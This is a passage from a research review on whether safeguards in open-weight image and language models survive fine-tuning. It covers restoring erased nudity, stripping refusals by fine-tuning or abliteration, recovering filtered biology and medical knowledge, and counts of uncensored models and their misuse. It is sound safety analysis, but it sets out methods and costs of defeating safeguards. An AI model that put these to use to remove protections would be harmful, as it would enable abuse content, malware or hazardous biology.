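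The edits were less precise on everyday objects. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each edited to erase a different object, and used an image classifier to identify the objects in their pictures. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2% before the edit. But its accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Sometimes the edit removed only a concept's most distinctive feature; for example, the model edited to erase churches often still produced them, but without crosses.

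Attention-based methods, such as Forget-Me-Not and MACE, weaken the unwanted concept by changing how the model's attention layers respond to it. Closed-form methods, such as Unified Concept Editing (UCE), calculate new attention weights from a formula instead of training the model.

### Losing an edit by accident

A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to draw a pet or a cartoon style may unintentionally restore a concept that had been erased from it. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuning it on three sets of anime-style pictures. They checked by hand that none of the pictures showed overt nudity. They used two erasure methods, ESD and SDD, and applied each to the full model and as a LoRA. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts.

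| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Not edited | 56.5% | 50.8% |
| ESD, full model | 11.5% | 27.4% |
| ESD, as a LoRA | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| SDD, full model | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| SDD, as a LoRA | 3.7% | 29.1% |

The first row shows that the same fine-tuning made the unedited model slightly less likely to draw nudity, so the anime pictures can't have taught the edited models to do it. The fine-tuning had weakened the edits themselves, though every edited model still produced much less nudity than the original.

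The choice of training pictures mattered too. Pokémon pictures raised the rate for the full ESD model from 11.5% to 17.8%, while a set that Kim and colleagues chose for being close to the border between safe and unsafe raised it to 40.0%. The nudity also returned early in training, before the model had properly learned the anime style, so stopping after a short run would not have avoided the problem.

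In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UCE to remove unsafe content, including nudity, violence and blood, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned the edited model on 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*, using methods that included DoRA, a relative of LoRA. They had people, rather than a detector, judge the pictures it generated from 50 prompts.

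| Model | Judged unsafe | Blocked by the output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 |
| Edited | 2 | 7 |
| Edited, then fully fine-tuned | 8 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned with LoRA | 11 | 4 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned with DoRA | 5 | 0 |

The second column makes the first harder to interpret, because nobody could judge the pictures that the output filter blacked out, and the filter blacked out fewer of them after fine-tuning. If all seven blocked pictures from the edited model were unsafe, that model produced nine unsafe pictures, one more than it did after full fine-tuning. Under that assumption, only the LoRA result is clearly worse than the edited model's.

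He and colleagues also tested a version of Flux.1, for which no pictures were blocked. The number of unsafe pictures fell from 11 to 3 after editing, then rose to 7 after fine-tuning. With only 50 prompts, the rise of four could be chance, but it agrees with the larger effects Kim and colleagues found.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used the smallest training set, four photographs of a particular dog. In *Erased but Recoverable*, they erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then trained each edited model for 200 steps to draw that dog. The table shows how often prompts for nudity succeeded.

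| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% |

These percentages overstate how much explicit imagery the models produced, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures. The changes in the percentages are more informative than their levels. Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as text to locate the concept, almost never failed before the dog photographs and failed in about a third of cases afterwards. When Li and colleagues used prompts that a program had optimised to get around the edit, its failure rate rose from 12% to 77%. A developer who tested only the finished edit would have ranked Co-Erasing among the best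 methods and had no warning of these failures.

ResAlign and SHACE did much better, and their designers built them to withstand fine-tuning.

### Relearning on purpose

Someone who wants the erased content back can train the model on it directly, which is a much harder test of erasure. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five art styles, but no sexual content, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then retrained the edited models in two ways, one for about 200 steps and the other for 500, and used an image classifier to check for the objects.

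| | Erased with ESD | Erased with UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After about 200 steps of retraining | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After 500 steps of the other kind | 47.0% | 58.3% |

ESD had removed the objects almost completely, but the shorter retraining restored them to slightly above their original level. Liu and Zhang timed the retraining for one object, a cassette player, and each run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. ESD's 1,000-step edit therefore gave little protection against someone willing to train for a few minutes.

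*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberate retraining also restores sexual content. Across six erasure methods, it raised the average rate of explicit nudity from 7.6% to 50.5% on Flux.1 and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test assumes that the original, unedited model is also public. In that case people can use the original instead of repairing the edited model, as many users did when Stability AI filtered version 2. The result therefore matters more as a warning about how much the edited models retain than as a practical way to restore the content.

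### Why erased concepts come back

The leading explanation is that an edit blocks the usual route to a concept but leaves most of the concept in the weights. Liu and Zhang express the goal of a typical erasure method as

$$p_\theta(x \in X_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in C_{\text{target}}$$

The model must never produce a picture from the unwanted set when given one of the targeted prompts. A model that meets this condition can still produce such pictures from other prompts, or after a small change to its weights.

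Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, give a related argument from information theory. Let x be a harmful picture with its caption, z the network's internal activity as it processes them, and y its output. The output depends on x only through the internal activity, so it can't contain more information about x than the activity does:

$$\text{MI}(x; z) \geq \text{MI}(x; y)$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one thing reveals about another. An edit can reduce the MI between a concept and a model's pictures almost to zero while the MI between the concept and the model itself stays large. Testing the pictures gives only a minimum for how much information about the concept the model retains.

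The inequality shows that a concept could survive inside the model, but experiments are needed to show that it does. Deliberate relearning is weaker evidence of survival than it looks, because a model can also learn a concept it never knew from new pictures. Creţu and colleagues, for example, taught Stable Diffusion to draw a Pokémon that it had never seen. A better test, which Liu and Zhang did not report, would compare how quickly an erased model and one that never knew the concept learn it from the same pictures.

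Accidental loss of a safeguard is much stronger evidence that the model could still draw what was supposedly erased. Four photographs of a dog contain no information about naked people, so a model that draws more nudity after training on them must have had that ability already.

Kim and colleagues trained one add-on on an erased model and another on the original, both with the same five pictures of sneakers, and then attached each to the original model. With the add-on from the erased model, the original model produced harmful images 62% of the time, compared with 32% with the other. The add-on trained on the erased model had apparently learned to counteract the erasure while learning about sneakers.

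It is less clear why harmless training pushes in that direction. Li and colleagues point to attention heads, small units in the network that each process the prompt and picture in their own way. Some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned erased models, the output of these heads was closer to the original model's than that of other heads. They conclude that an edit stored in such heads is easy to lose, because further training tends to restore the heads' old behaviour. He and colleagues suggest instead that single neurons handle several unrelated concepts, so training on a cartoon style can reactivate nudity. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

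### Attempts to make edits last

Kim and colleagues proposed storing the safety edit in a separate LoRA. Users would detach it, fine-tune the original model, then reattach it, so the fine-tuning would not change the edit. This worked well for ESD, where the rate of exposed body parts rose only from 4.5% to 6.1%. The method could suit a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but on a home computer it depends on the user reattaching the LoRA.

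GIFT does not need the user's cooperation. Abdalla and colleagues alternate between two kinds of training before the model's release. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, to preserve the model's other abilities. The other uses harmful pictures and minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_m, c_m, t) - \epsilon\|^2\right] + \beta \sum_j \text{MSE}\left(z_m^{(j)}, \epsilon_m^{(j)}\right)$$

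The first term is the usual training objective with a minus sign, so the model gets worse at removing noise from a harmful picture x_m with caption c_m. The second makes the network's activity z at each layer j resemble random noise, and β sets the weight of this term. Abdalla and colleagues adapted the second term from a defence for language models to try to solve the problem of surviving representations.

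The GIFT paper tested its method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test for sexual content used 40 pictures, half to protect the model and half to attack it. The paper reports that the protected model still produced noise or failed pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of deliberate retraining, while explicit content quickly returned with ESD. This is the longest resistance to deliberate retraining that any of these studies reports for sexual content. But the paper gives only sample pictures as evidence, with no count of how many attempts failed, and the test ended at 2,500 steps.

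The results for art were weaker. GIFT kept Van Gogh's style out for about 600 steps, compared with fewer than 100 for ESD. After that, the model began to copy the pictures in the attack set but still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. An older method, IMMA, blocked the style throughout, but it also made the model much worse at learning harmless things. GIFT may have partly failed because it keeps the model useful to people who want to fine-tune it. Abdalla and colleagues protected against only one concept at a time, and they warn that better fine-tuning methods could get around the defence.

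Li and colleagues designed SHACE based on their explanation of the failures. It finds the 30 attention heads that change least during ordinary fine-tuning and leaves them unchanged, so the edit has to change other parts of the network. In a test that erased the concept of guns, the failure rate rose from 0% to 8% after 600 steps of training on images of a dog.

The paper's own comparison casts some doubt on its explanation of why SHACE works. With no heads protected, the failure rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% after 200 steps of fine-tuning. Protecting the 30 most stable heads held it to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, held it to 4%. Protecting the stable heads worked better against optimised prompts, with a failure rate of 16% compared with 42% and 38% for the other two choices. However, most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. Protecting some heads clearly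 helped, but the choice of heads may matter less.

Li and colleagues tested SHACE only against harmless fine-tuning. They acknowledge that no existing method of this kind, including theirs, can guarantee protection against someone who retrains the model on the erased concept.

### How realistic the tests are

Many defences were designed to resist adversarial prompts rather than retraining. *VisualErase* (2026) describes three methods published in 2024 and 2025, RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, as responses to the discovery that reworded or optimised prompts could get around an edit. Defending against such prompts makes sense for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but people who download a model's weights can also retrain it.

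The tests of accidental loss resemble ordinary use. Many people train a model on a few photographs of a pet or a few hundred cartoon pictures, and some of them would probably weaken an edit without noticing. If they shared the variant, other people would get a weaker safeguard than the developer released. However, the tests are short, and the longest run for SHACE was 600 steps.

The tests of deliberate relearning are much smaller than the biggest community projects. Each attack on GIFT used 20 pictures, about as many as people use to train a LoRA of one face. The hobbyist who restored sexual content to SDXL used 6.7 million pictures and 40 million training samples. Even if each of the 2,500 steps in GIFT's test had used four pictures, the total would be 10,000 samples, or one four-thousandth as many. GIFT might still resist relearning at the hobbyist's scale, but nothing in its results makes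 this likely, since Van Gogh's style had partly returned after 600 steps.

An edit that resists small attempts to restore the erased concept would still stop some beginners, at least until someone with more resources shared a model with the concept restored. To estimate how long such an edit would last after release, researchers would need to test it against a well-funded group with a large dataset, and none of these studies did.

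### Whether any released model relied on erasure

It is unclear whether any widely used image model has shipped with one of these published methods. The closest known cases are Black Forest Labs' suppression training for Flux.1 Kontext and Stability AI's "safety LoRAs", but neither company describes its method in enough detail to show how similar it is to ESD or GIFT.

Kim and colleagues treat an earlier Flux.1 model as safety-trained, and found that it produced more undressed figures after 1,500 training steps on Pokémon pictures. When prompts asked for artists' signatures, the share of its pictures that included them rose from 3% to 25% after 2,000 steps. Black Forest Labs had not published what safety training the model received, so while this looks like the return of something the company had suppressed, it could also be an effect of how the company polished the model's output.

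Unlike data filtering, erasure therefore has no public record of how long it lasts. If a developer released a popular model with a documented erasure method and never published the unedited weights, the time until a good unrestricted variant appeared would be the first real-world measurement.

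## The same tests on open-weight language models

In 2023, researchers undid the refusal training of a large open-weight language model for less than $200. Three years later, an automated tool can do this on a single graphics processor, and more than a thousand accounts have published models without refusals. Filtering a whole technical subject out of the training data has lasted longer in experiments, although reversing it may cost under $100 for someone who already has the right documents.

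### Fine-tuning against refusals

Developers usually add refusal training after a model has learned from a vast amount of text. The model therefore keeps the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses, much as an image model keeps most of an erased concept.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, summarizes the early results. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 in computing. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples to undo safety training. Qi and colleagues found that a few harmful examples weakened safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. The weakness therefore isn't unique to open weights, although a company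 can shut down such a service.

Newer models have not resisted tampering much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching through 40 settings for each attack on each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. Some of the 21 were versions from before the developer's final training and had few refusals to lose, but the result also holds for all the safety-trained models.

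The limit on lost knowledge matters because a damaged model can agree to every request and still be useless. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, some models scored as more harmful but had lost much of their ability.

Language models can also still lose safeguards by accident. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) covers models including the smaller of the two open-weight gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The finding in its title resembles the result for image models that lost an edit after training on four photographs of a dog.

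OpenAI ran its own test on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. Its researchers trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI therefore knew when it published the weights that a capable attacker could undo the model's refusal training.

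### Editing refusals out of the weights

Some methods remove refusals without training the model on harmful answers. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found that a single direction in a model's internal activity (a pattern in the numbers it computes) largely controlled whether it refused. Suppressing that pattern stopped the refusals and left most other behaviour intact. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that this edit, known as abliteration, takes a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor.

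The developer of a newer editing method had claimed that the original kind of edit increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same family, including Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Each edit had a nominal budget of 100 automated trials and a cap on how far it could shift the model's predictions for the start of its answers. Another AI model then judged how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited models still refused.

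After the original kind of edit, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. With the newer method, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. The increase clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs only for OLMo with the original kind of edit. Gemma's increase came entirely from a set of prompts asking for malicious code, and on the public benchmarks the newer Gemma refused less than its predecessor. A developer who tested one model with one method could have concluded that refusals were becoming either more or less resistant to editing.

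The study also measures how much of the safeguards remains after a fixed number of trials, and someone with more patience could run more than 100. Young ran the newer method only once per model, so those results in particular could change.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger of an edited model depends mostly on what it could do before the edit.

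### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that later fine-tuning won't remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the designers' claims with outside testers' results. Designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other people attacked them. Part of this gap may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, which is within the range that designers report.

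The results from Hossain and colleagues don't have that problem, because they applied the same attacks to every model. Five of their 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences. One was trained with TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training, and another with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Each of the five failed against at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defences' designers had published, so a poor copy of a defence can't explain the failures.

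A defence can also work against one kind of tampering and fail against another. Young describes a method that trained Llama 3 to resist suppression of its refusal pattern, which cut that attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. But when other researchers edited the weights of models protected against fine-tuning, the edits succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on an unprotected model.

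Defences that do last tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer would then have to choose between a safeguard and a product that people like, as Stability AI did with version 2.0.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

Removing a model's refusals alone can't recover something the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained some models on all the data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons.

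The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the main training set. For the last part of training, a milder version added a second stage, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This reduced the share of documents removed in that part from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training, and a full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s.

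O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

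The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, going through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected with circuit breaking or a related method. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subjects.

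O'Brien and colleagues ran four 10,000-step attacks in about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer data-centre processor. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to estimate that one full attack costs about $50. It also describes 10,000 steps as the most it takes to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe it as how far the resistance extends. Either way, the filtering run took nearly 300 times as many GPU-hours as one attack.

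O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands, and suggest that the documents may be harder to get than the computing power. The benchmark project that supplied their documents cost over $200,000, which also covered writing the test questions. They infer from this that good training material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how good it would have to be. As with the retrained image models, if the first person to pay for this shares the documents or the finished model, others don't have to pay again.

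### When the prompt contains the answer

A language model can use facts in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a research paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model first and then supplied the abstract, every defence failed, including the two combined.

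This weakness matters more for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same paper without a model, which limits how much extra help the model gives. This is true for a single fact in a single abstract, but less clearly so for a task that requires finding and connecting many papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a large model can research a subject it lacks knowledge of.

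### A filter that made little difference

The tests of gpt-oss are the main evidence from a model that millions of people use. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data did not have the same cut. After the same training to remove refusals, both models reached similar scores on biology, so the cut had no substantial effect.

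This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject from it. A model trained on half as many biology papers is still trained on many, and facts that appear in several papers would mostly remain in the data. The two models also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect.

Wallace and colleagues then made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and trained the model on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with web browsing. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored below o3, another closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one, where it led by one point. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about equally. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded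 the model did not reach the "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the model had limited ability and that similar open models existed, rather than that its safeguards would last. That argument weakens as models improve. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

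### Later tests of filtering

Four studies from 2026 repeated parts of the filtering experiment. All four found that filtering works on the model as released, and three found that bigger models lose more from it. The four studies differ on how hard filtering is to undo.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared two ways of removing medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One discarded whole training documents, and the other hid only the medical words and phrases inside them. Hiding words and phrases left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Discarding whole documents left it about as good as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute.

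*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues also stored subjects such as virology and nuclear physics in separate modules of one model, which the developer can delete before release. The trimmed model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, but the test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that fine-tuning on more would partly restore the deleted knowledge.

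How much worse a model does at first is a poor guide to how long the safeguard will last. Rathi and Radford also tested unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to forget a subject, much as concept erasure does with images. The model that had unlearned medicine did worse on medical text at first than the filtered models, but it recovered faster. Recovery took only 1.5 times as many tokens after whole documents were removed as after unlearning, but 13 times as many after phrases were hidden.

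In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a model with about a billion parameters recovered from document filtering after only 0.10 million tokens of medical articles. Glarou and Jaggi then made recovery harder by using the discarded documents during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

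$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{removed}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the model's prediction error on each set of documents, η for the size of an ordinary step, and c for the strength of the suppression. The first step makes the model better at predicting the documents it keeps, and the second makes it worse at predicting the removed ones. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, with little loss elsewhere. That is still a tiny amount, which an H100 would process in less than a minute at the computing speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

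Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use these models to study and design proteins. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the sequences they had removed.

| Model | What the filter removed | Goal of the fine-tuning | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
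| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Documents related to biological weapons | Answering test questions | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | Medical documents | Predicting medical articles as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same, with suppression during training | Medical documents | The same | 2.09 million tokens |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | 12 to 20 H100-hours, $47 to $79 |

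The first two rows differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably largely because the attacks had different goals. A model gets better at predicting medical articles as soon as it learns their vocabulary and layout, but it needs to know the relevant fact to answer a question. The smaller figure is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model can regain expert knowledge from 0.10 million tokens. The larger figure may still understate the protection in practice, because the attackers already had a collection of relevant documents.

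The studies also conflict on whether recovery gets harder as models grow. For protein models, the compute needed for recovery rose with size, from at most 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 650 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed could become a real obstacle for much larger models. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, however, undoing the removal of whole documents took slightly fewer tokens in the largest model than in the smallest. Undoing the hiding of phrases took somewhat more tokens in the largest model, and undoing suppression took more than five times as many. One difference between the studies is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more. Nobody has run either test on a model close to the size of today's best open-weight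 ones.

### Whole subjects and simple tendencies

Filtering has had much less success against behaviour such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research that removing data on an entire field of science or engineering can produce a fairly durable safeguard, but removing data on a narrow scientific topic, or on simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not.

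O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that technical knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents has no other way to learn them, while a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. Rathi and Radford similarly note that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the same words in other contexts. A little fine-tuning can teach it to combine them.

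Filtering training data to remove a tendency can even backfire. Two earlier studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, removed toxic and other harmful text, then gave the models safety training. Some of those models were easier to trick with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. A model may need some examples of abuse in its training data to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of one of Maini's filtered models and found that the variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

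The pattern fits the evidence so far, but it rests on a handful of experiments that also differ in model size, filter and attack. "Durable" here means only that recovery takes millions of tokens of specialised text rather than a hundred examples. Maiwald and colleagues removed a whole domain, then restored it for under $80 because the missing protein sequences are mostly public. Their result suggests that a filter on a technical subject protects best when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere.

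Casper and colleagues single out hacking as an ability where the knowledge needed for attack and defence is so intertwined that a filter might not be able to separate the two.

### Who publishes uncensored models

There is a public record of people removing refusal training from language models, but almost none of people trying to undo filtering. Users call a model "uncensored" when someone has removed its refusals. The newest count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are smaller files that run on ordinary computers.

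| | Makers of originals | Publishers of compressed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | At least 1,055 | At least 1,011 |
| Files | 3,471 | 8,164 |
| Concentration | 22 accounts made 31% | 3 accounts made 52% |

Most makers publish only occasionally, and 61% published a single model. Only 24% of makers also published compressed copies. Copying is run more like a service. The systems are partly automated, and in one case users can request conversions on a public page. One of the three busiest copying accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 files. 10a Labs says that copies from such accounts survive elsewhere, so removing one account has a limited effect, much as it did for image models.

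Production rose suddenly in November 2025, when a tool appeared that let makers edit a model with one command. They published about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. By early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. That would leave roughly 155 a month made in other ways, well above the earlier rate, so the tool probably wasn't the only reason for the growth. The number of makers also rose, from about 640 to over 1,055. Changing a model took less skill than before, although the models themselves had not become less safe in those months.

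10a Labs dated each upload but did not report how long after a base model's release the first uncensored version appeared. The delay can be short, since one account published uncensored versions of models from 72 families in 79 days. For a popular new model, most of the delay may be the time before someone starts the work.

Companies also help produce uncensored models. One commercial AI service paid a well-known maker for a custom one, and other users then published 73 compressed copies of it.

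### Misuse and what the counts leave out

An earlier census, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found many more uncensored models. It identified 11,598 on Hugging Face by tracing which models and datasets others derived from. The count included compressed copies as well as originals, and any model that lacked safeguards, whether or not someone had removed them. Twenty-five models had more than a million downloads each, but these figures don't measure demand for tampered models, because the most downloaded, with over 19 million, was one that Mistral AI had released without moderation.

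Lin and colleagues also found that 52 of 188 web-based AI applications ran on uncensored models. Their purposes included hacking help, malicious code and erotic role-play, some of which involved children. At least a quarter of the open models behind such applications were used in ways that violated their licence terms. Three underground forums had 32 listings related to uncensored models, and experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. Medeiros and colleagues saw the same kind of teaching on an image forum.

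By March 2026, 10a Labs had found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It used GPT-5 to classify them and labeled 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Nobody checked a sample of the classifications by hand, so the 25% is approximate.

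The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, months before the editing tool appeared. 10a Labs links this rise to a separate program that had made compressed models easy to install. If that is right, the number of applications depends more on how easily people can run uncensored models than on how many of those models exist.

These figures show that misuse happens, but they don't measure how much harm it causes. An application on GitHub may have no users, and a malicious one may not work. People also want uncensored models for fiction, for security research, or because ordinary models refuse too many innocent questions. Some downloads are automated, and a small model without refusals may contain too little knowledge to help a criminal. In other ways, the figures understate misuse, because 10a Labs searched only public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, and someone planning a serious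 crime has good reason to edit a model privately.

Harmful text is also harder to trace to its source than a fake photograph. Cui and colleagues could collect abusive videos from a forum and estimate which model had made them, but the victim of a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whether that model had been trained to refuse.

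## How far the image record carries over to language models

The history of open-weight image models is a good guide to what happens to refusal training in language models, a fair guide to what happens to filters on hacking knowledge, and a poor guide to what happens to filters on biological weapons knowledge. How well the comparison holds depends on what capability a safeguard removes, who wants it back, how hard it is to restore, how much damage a few people could do with it, and whether they could use another model instead.

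### Missing knowledge and withheld answers

Refusal training is closer to concept erasure than to Stable Diffusion 2's data filter. A language model trained to refuse still has the answers it withholds, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 had learned little about naked bodies. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves a model's underlying abilities almost unchanged, so a little further training can revive them.

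Filtering a language model's training text resembles filtering an image model's training pictures, but the removed material can tolerate less error. A viewer may accept a picture with a badly drawn hand, while laboratory instructions with one wrong step may not work at all. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filters hold up better for precise facts than for general tendencies.

Language models may be able to combine what they learn from filtered data, much as image models can combine "child" with "glasses". Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether a dangerous ability could emerge from harmless documents that all passed the filter. They cite research suggesting that language models can piece together general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. If larger models are better at this, filters will become less effective as models grow, which is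 what Creţu and colleagues expect for image models.

### Who wants the content back

A large number of people wanted sexual images, and the developers who restored filtered models' ability to generate them worked openly. Demand for uncensored language models works the same way. Casper (2025) said in a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would return about 7,000 models.

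Few people want help with a biological weapon, and they can't organise openly the way image-model users did. They can't, for example, post the error curve from a training run for this purpose and ask strangers what went wrong.

The people who restored sexual content to image models were mostly not the ones who abused it. AstraliteHeart, for example, wanted to generate better cartoons. Biologists could end up in a similar position. If a developer filters out all of virology, vaccine researchers have a good reason to put it back, and they can do so openly and with grant money. Someone with worse intentions would then only have to download the result. A filter limited to documents about weapons would give honest scientists less reason to undo it, but Casper and colleagues conclude that filters on narrow scientific topics don't last as well.

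Hacking is much more like the image case. Security companies have money and a legal reason to want models that can find flaws in software, so a restored model could come from a respectable firm.

### Where replacement data would come from

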